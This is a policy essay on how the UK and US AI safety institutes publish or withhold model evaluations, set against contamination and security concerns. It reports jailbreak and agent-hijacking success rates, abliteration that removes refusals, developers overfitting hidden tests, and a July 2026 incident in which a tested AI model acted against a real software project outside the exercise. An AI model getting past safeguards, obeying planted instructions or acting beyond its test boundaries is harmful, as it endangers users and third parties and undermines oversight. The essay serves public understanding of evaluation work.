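The British institute published its first results in May 2024. It had tested five large language models, which it identified only by colours. Several of them answered questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training, and simple attempts to get around the safeguards worked on all five. This was a useful warning about the technology as a whole, but a hospital choosing a chatbot could do little with it, because it couldn't tell which of the results, if any, applied to the product it was about to buy.

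By the end of that year the institute was naming models in joint reports with the Americans, and it later did so alone. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model attempted 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and became the second to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute has also published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It cited internal tests from 2025 alongside those results, so some of its findings come out after a delay.

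The institute keeps many of its test questions and other details of its methods private. In 2024 it explained that people who knew the details could manipulate the tests. It has released Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, which CAISI also uses. Outsiders can therefore check how the software gives questions to a model and scores the answers, but they often can't check whether the questions are good.

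In October 2026 the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a report on a failure of its own. During a test that July, an AI model had acted against a real software project outside the exercise. The institute replayed the scenario to find out why. Anthropic, which made the model, published a separate assessment, so readers can compare the two accounts.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

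In its best-known report, published in September 2025, CAISI concluded that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It had tested three DeepSeek models against leading American models on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap in ability was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

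The security results attracted more attention. When testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that testers planted in their tasks. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

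Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, objected that CAISI had presented DeepSeek's models as a threat despite finding no hidden malicious code or data theft. He was right that a model can be easy to misuse without being a spying tool. But a company that builds an email assistant on R1-0528 has good reason to care whether a stranger's message can take it over, whatever DeepSeek intended.

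Other critics suspected the government's motives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced the results and warned that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to check Chinese models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, a test that can detect only one country's propaganda.

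CAISI's later work suggests that it doesn't only publish results that make Chinese models look bad. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers tried 31 publicly known attacks for hijacking AI agents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. The model also withstood tailor-made attacks better than the other open-weight models tested, though less well than the closed American ones.

The same report shows why readers need to know how the tests were run. CAISI tested the safeguards of the American models as the public receives them, including any extra filters the developer adds. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers, and warned that the service run by the model's developer, Z.ai, might give different results. The safeguard scores therefore partly compare a finished service with a bare model. That comparison is fair for a company planning to download GLM-5.2, but less so for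 one that would use it through Z.ai.

Disclosing the full method does not correct a bias in the choice of models. CAISI's reports on single models since the start of 2025 all appear to concern Chinese ones. An innocent explanation is that CAISI can download open-weight models without permission, whereas it tests closed American models under voluntary agreements. Officials had renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI by May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Even so, someone who read only CAISI's reports might conclude that dangerous models come mainly from China.

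### The halt in June 2026

The US government was already leaving some AI safety work unpublished before 2026. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, had never released a report on an October 2024 red-teaming exercise. In the exercise, at a security conference in Virginia, researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. People familiar with the matter told Wired that the report was one of several AI documents held back for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, outgoing officials withheld it mainly to avoid a political argument, not for security reasons.

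The 2026 halt began with the June 2 executive order that also led to the classified benchmarks and the unpublished review framework. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The reported reason, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, was concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing and share its results inside the government. No official text of the instruction is public, so it is unclear whether it covered every model.

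Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on June 26. Budd (2026) accepted that the government had to protect critical infrastructure, and he welcomed the NSA's involvement. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The title of the press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), leaves out that qualifier.

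Three weeks later, on July 17, CAISI published its full report on GLM-5.2, having finished the assessment on July 8 (CAISI, 2026). Budd's letter may have helped bring about the release, or the pause may never have applied to Chinese models.

On August 13 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had been "blocked from publishing model assessment reports" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His main, narrower complaint was that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He quoted a CAISI report from July, so he knew that other work was still coming out.

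The report on GLM-5.2 supports his complaint. It covers the model's abilities, its resistance to hijacking and its safeguards, but has no section on censorship. Security is a poor explanation for that omission, since hackers gain nothing from learning that a chatbot repeats the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. Officials may have wanted to avoid offending China, or a small staff may have prioritized hacking.

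On November 8 the Associated Press reported, in an article carried by ABC News, that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or soften findings to please the industry, while others hoped the centre would gain influence and money. There is no public evidence yet that either has happened.

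The claim that the centre had stopped publishing is too broad. It released at least the following after the June instruction:

| Date in 2026 | What came out | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2, 21 pages | General ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards |
| July 23 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute | Hacking |
| September 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Hacking |
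| October 28 | DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI published through a partnership with the centre | Risks in chemistry |
| November 24 | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task | Testing methods |

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives the date of the September assessment. The chemistry test comes from FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The draft guidance comes from NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites public comments.

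Three evaluations of Chinese models appeared after the instruction. The public record shows no separate evaluation of an American model after it, but there had been none in the previous year either. The last known ones were the joint reports of late 2024. It is therefore hard to tell what the public lost in June, because we don't know whether CAISI planned to publish tests of American models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was still testing leading models, so unpublished results probably exist.

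### Results from other institutes

Some of the information that CAISI does not publish becomes available from other sources. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses found by the British government's institute and none found by CAISI. The British institute is much larger, so it may have found more. Either way, an American hospital can learn about some American models from the British institute's work.

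Joint reports also give some protection against political interference. If the White House had wanted to soften a finding about Kimi K3, the British institute would have had to agree or take its name off the report. This protection works only when both institutes have seen the evidence, and either may defer to the other to preserve the partnership.

Independent tests of the same model are better still. Within about three months of GLM-5.3's release, CAISI, Anthropic and the Japanese government's AI safety institute had all published tests of its hacking ability. In a detailed report released on October 30, the Japanese institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If one of them had badly misjudged the model, the others' tests would probably have exposed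 the error.

Readers can also compare reports from the same institute. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on a hacking test called ExploitBench. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the same model 24% on the same test, without explaining the difference. Chance or different settings could account for it, and the difference is small compared with the American models' lead, but nobody could have asked about it if either report had stayed secret.

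Few outsiders can repeat a test of an unreleased American model, because most have no access to it. For such models, a test by a second institute may be the only independent check the public gets.

### What a score tells an attacker

The halt was reportedly for security reasons, so it matters whether a published score would help someone attack a computer or make a weapon. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives ExploitBench scores for several American models, including 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Officials might have wanted to hide this kind of figure.

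ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of possible milestones the model reaches, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

Someone who reads "57.2%" learns that Mythos Preview is good at this work, but not how to get access to the model or how to attack an up-to-date copy of Chrome. CAISI's summary scores reveal even less, and no attacker can work out a technique from them. CAISI combines results from many tests on a scale where every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance on some task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91%.

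A score for an open-weight model could be more useful to an attacker than a score for a closed one, because he can use it to choose which model to download. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on July 23, when the model's weights were due to be released by July 27. It showed that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks.

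A government that withholds its own hacking scores keeps very little from attackers. Suppose an attacker has five open-weight models to choose from and needs a day to try each. The score saves him four days at most, while a working attack might save him months. He can also find similar scores elsewhere. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai published its own hacking results for GLM-5.3, which trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench. The research group Epoch AI also ranks models on hacking, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models.

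Publishing evaluations helps defenders more than attackers. In the Kimi K3 assessment, testers asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. Publishing that finding gives the managers of such networks a reason to secure them soon.

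She also needs to know the test's limits, which the institutes published. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. One success in ten attempts also gives only a rough estimate, since the true success rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%.

Publishing an evaluation becomes more dangerous as its findings become more specific. An attacker gains little more than vague encouragement from learning that a model helps beginners with laboratory work. But if he learns that it reliably solves a particular step in making a pathogen, he knows he no longer needs an expert for that step. An institute could publish the first finding and share the second only with the developer and the people responsible for biosecurity.

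Failure rates fall somewhere in between. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so readers have some reason to want a second opinion, but companies can learn from the figures that they cannot rely on those safeguards. An attacker can also learn that he would probably succeed if he tried, though publishing the prompts would help him more because he would not have to write his own.

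### When a published prompt stops working

Even prompts may become less useful over time once they are published, because developers can train a model to resist attacks they have read about. When CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, they often made its answers less detailed. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked either.

A company can add a new defence to a closed model for all its users at once. Nobody can update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a prompt that gets past the refusals of one of those copies will always work on it. Such a prompt may matter less for open-weight models, though, because people can alter their own copy to remove its refusals, a process called abliteration, and then they don't need the prompt.

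Security is therefore a much better reason to withhold working prompts than to withhold scores for a model that is already on sale. An unreleased model is a harder case, because an exceptional score could encourage a foreign government to steal it. The institute could wait to publish the score until the model's release, which is usually only weeks away, since the public has little use for it before then.

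### How much publication spoils a test

The other technical reason for secrecy is contamination, and there is good evidence that later models learn the answers to published tests. SWE-Bench Verified is a public test in which models fix real bugs in well-known open-source programs. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the description of a bug and asked which file contained the bug, which should have been hard without seeing the program's files. The models picked the right file up to 76% of the time for problems in the test, but at most 53% of the time for problems from programs outside it. OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-Bench Verified, stopped relying on it in early 2026 after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions.

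CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and its rivals also hint at the problem. PortBench is a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

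GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by less than six points on the public test and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on CAISI's private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but the two tests require different skills, and Opus 4.8 also did much worse on the private one. We can't tell from the scores whether a model has memorized old answers or is bad at translating programs.

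The harm from publishing test questions depends on how many the institute releases. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a new model can answer 60% of them without having seen them before. If the institute has published 20 questions and the model has memorised them all, it gets those 20 right and 108 of the other 180, for a score of 64%. If the institute excludes the published questions, the score returns to 60%. So an institute that writes enough questions can release a sample to show readers what its test is like, with almost no loss of accuracy.

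Institutes have more reason to hide their safeguard questions than their ability questions. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous abilities looks more dangerous than it is, so the institute may raise a false alarm. But if a model has learned to refuse the exact requests in a safeguard test, it looks safer than it is, and people may come to harm. CAISI's practice broadly fits this, since most of the ability tests in its GLM-5.2 report are public, while its own tests of safeguards and hijacking are private.

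### The limits of hidden questions

*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform NIST launched in July 2026 that grades models on "exclusive data". Keeping test questions hidden is the obvious response to contamination, and ISED's guidance recommends holding some back, but hidden questions can still leak.

To test a closed model, an institute normally has to send its questions to the developer's computers. CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services but ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so its private questions were better protected from the Chinese developers than from the American ones. With the American developers, it had to rely on its terms of access and their good faith. The European Commission can make a developer switch off its logs, which would help protect private questions, and CAISI could ask for the same commitment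 in its agreements.

A developer can also overfit a hidden test without seeing it. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a company submits 20 versions of a model, each able to answer 80% of such questions. By luck, the best of the 20 will typically score about 87%. If the company releases that version and advertises its score, it overstates the model's ability by about seven points. An institute can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts, or by testing the chosen version again with new questions.

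Keeping questions secret also makes faulty ones harder to find. Outsiders cannot check whether PortBench marks a correct program as wrong, so they have to trust CAISI when it says that GLM-5.2 is weaker than its developer claimed. An institute could let another country's institute read its private questions and publish an opinion on them, or it could release each set of questions after retiring it. Releasing sets would be difficult for a centre as small as CAISI, because experts would have to spend time writing replacements.

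### Encryption warnings without the algorithms

Most evaluations are still useful with the dangerous details removed. The encryption warnings of December 2026 are a harder case, because the dangerous details are most of what people want to know. Three days after the NSA's warning, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in encryption now in use. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods.

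The case for this secrecy is strong. The name of a faulty program usually gives an attacker only a place to start, but one with a capable AI model might need little more than the name of the algorithm, because two companies' models had already found weaknesses in it or in something similar. Those findings also suggest that the secret may not last. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

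Outsiders can already check a little. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This confirmation is stronger evidence than a repeated press release, although the agency has not publicly explained how it reached this view. The companies also said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected, and that they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. Their warning is more believable because they are spending their own money to follow the advice they gave others.

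A bank that is told which encryption to adopt can switch to it without knowing what is wrong with the old kind, but it won't know how quickly to move or which of its hundreds of systems to change first. Officials could help by listing more algorithms as safe, but a longer list also makes it easier to work out which ones are flawed. If a bank uses ten algorithms and officials clear eight, readers can infer that the problem is probably in the other two.

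### Borrowing from software security

Security researchers have dealt with a smaller version of this problem for decades. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report.

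In 2025 Project Zero began announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it. It names the company and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Everyone can then see that a flaw exists and when they will learn more.

Officials could copy most of this for encryption without naming the algorithm. They could publish when they received the findings, how many independent cryptographers have checked them, and when the next public update is due. They could also say whether the evidence is a written proof, a successful attack on a test system or an estimate by an AI company, because the bank would probably respond to each at a different speed.

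A 90-day deadline would be reckless here. A company can often fix its own program in weeks, but an encryption algorithm has to be replaced by thousands of organisations, some of which use it in equipment they rarely update. Attackers may also have stored old messages, hoping to read them later, and no fix can protect those. Instead, a panel of cryptographers from outside the government and the two companies could review the secrecy every six months and publish its reasons for any extension.

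Before releasing its full technical report, the government could also run it through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Nobody can recover the report from the string, but changing even one word of the report would change the string. When the government releases the report, anyone can run the same calculation and confirm that officials have not rewritten it since publishing the string.

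If the report were only a sentence naming an algorithm, an attacker could hash the sentence with each likely name until he found a match. Adding a long random number to the report before hashing it prevents that. The government would also have to choose a hash function that the new discoveries do not weaken.

A matching string would prove when the report existed and that nobody had altered it, but not that it was correct. To test whether it was correct, independent cryptographers could privately set the companies a fresh problem, such as a message encrypted with a key only the cryptographers know. If the companies decrypted it, even a sceptic would have to accept that the attack worked. If the weakness was real but still too slow to exploit, the cryptographers would have to check the mathematics instead, perhaps with proof-checking software. They could then publish a short statement of what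 they checked and how long they thought the old encryption would remain safe.
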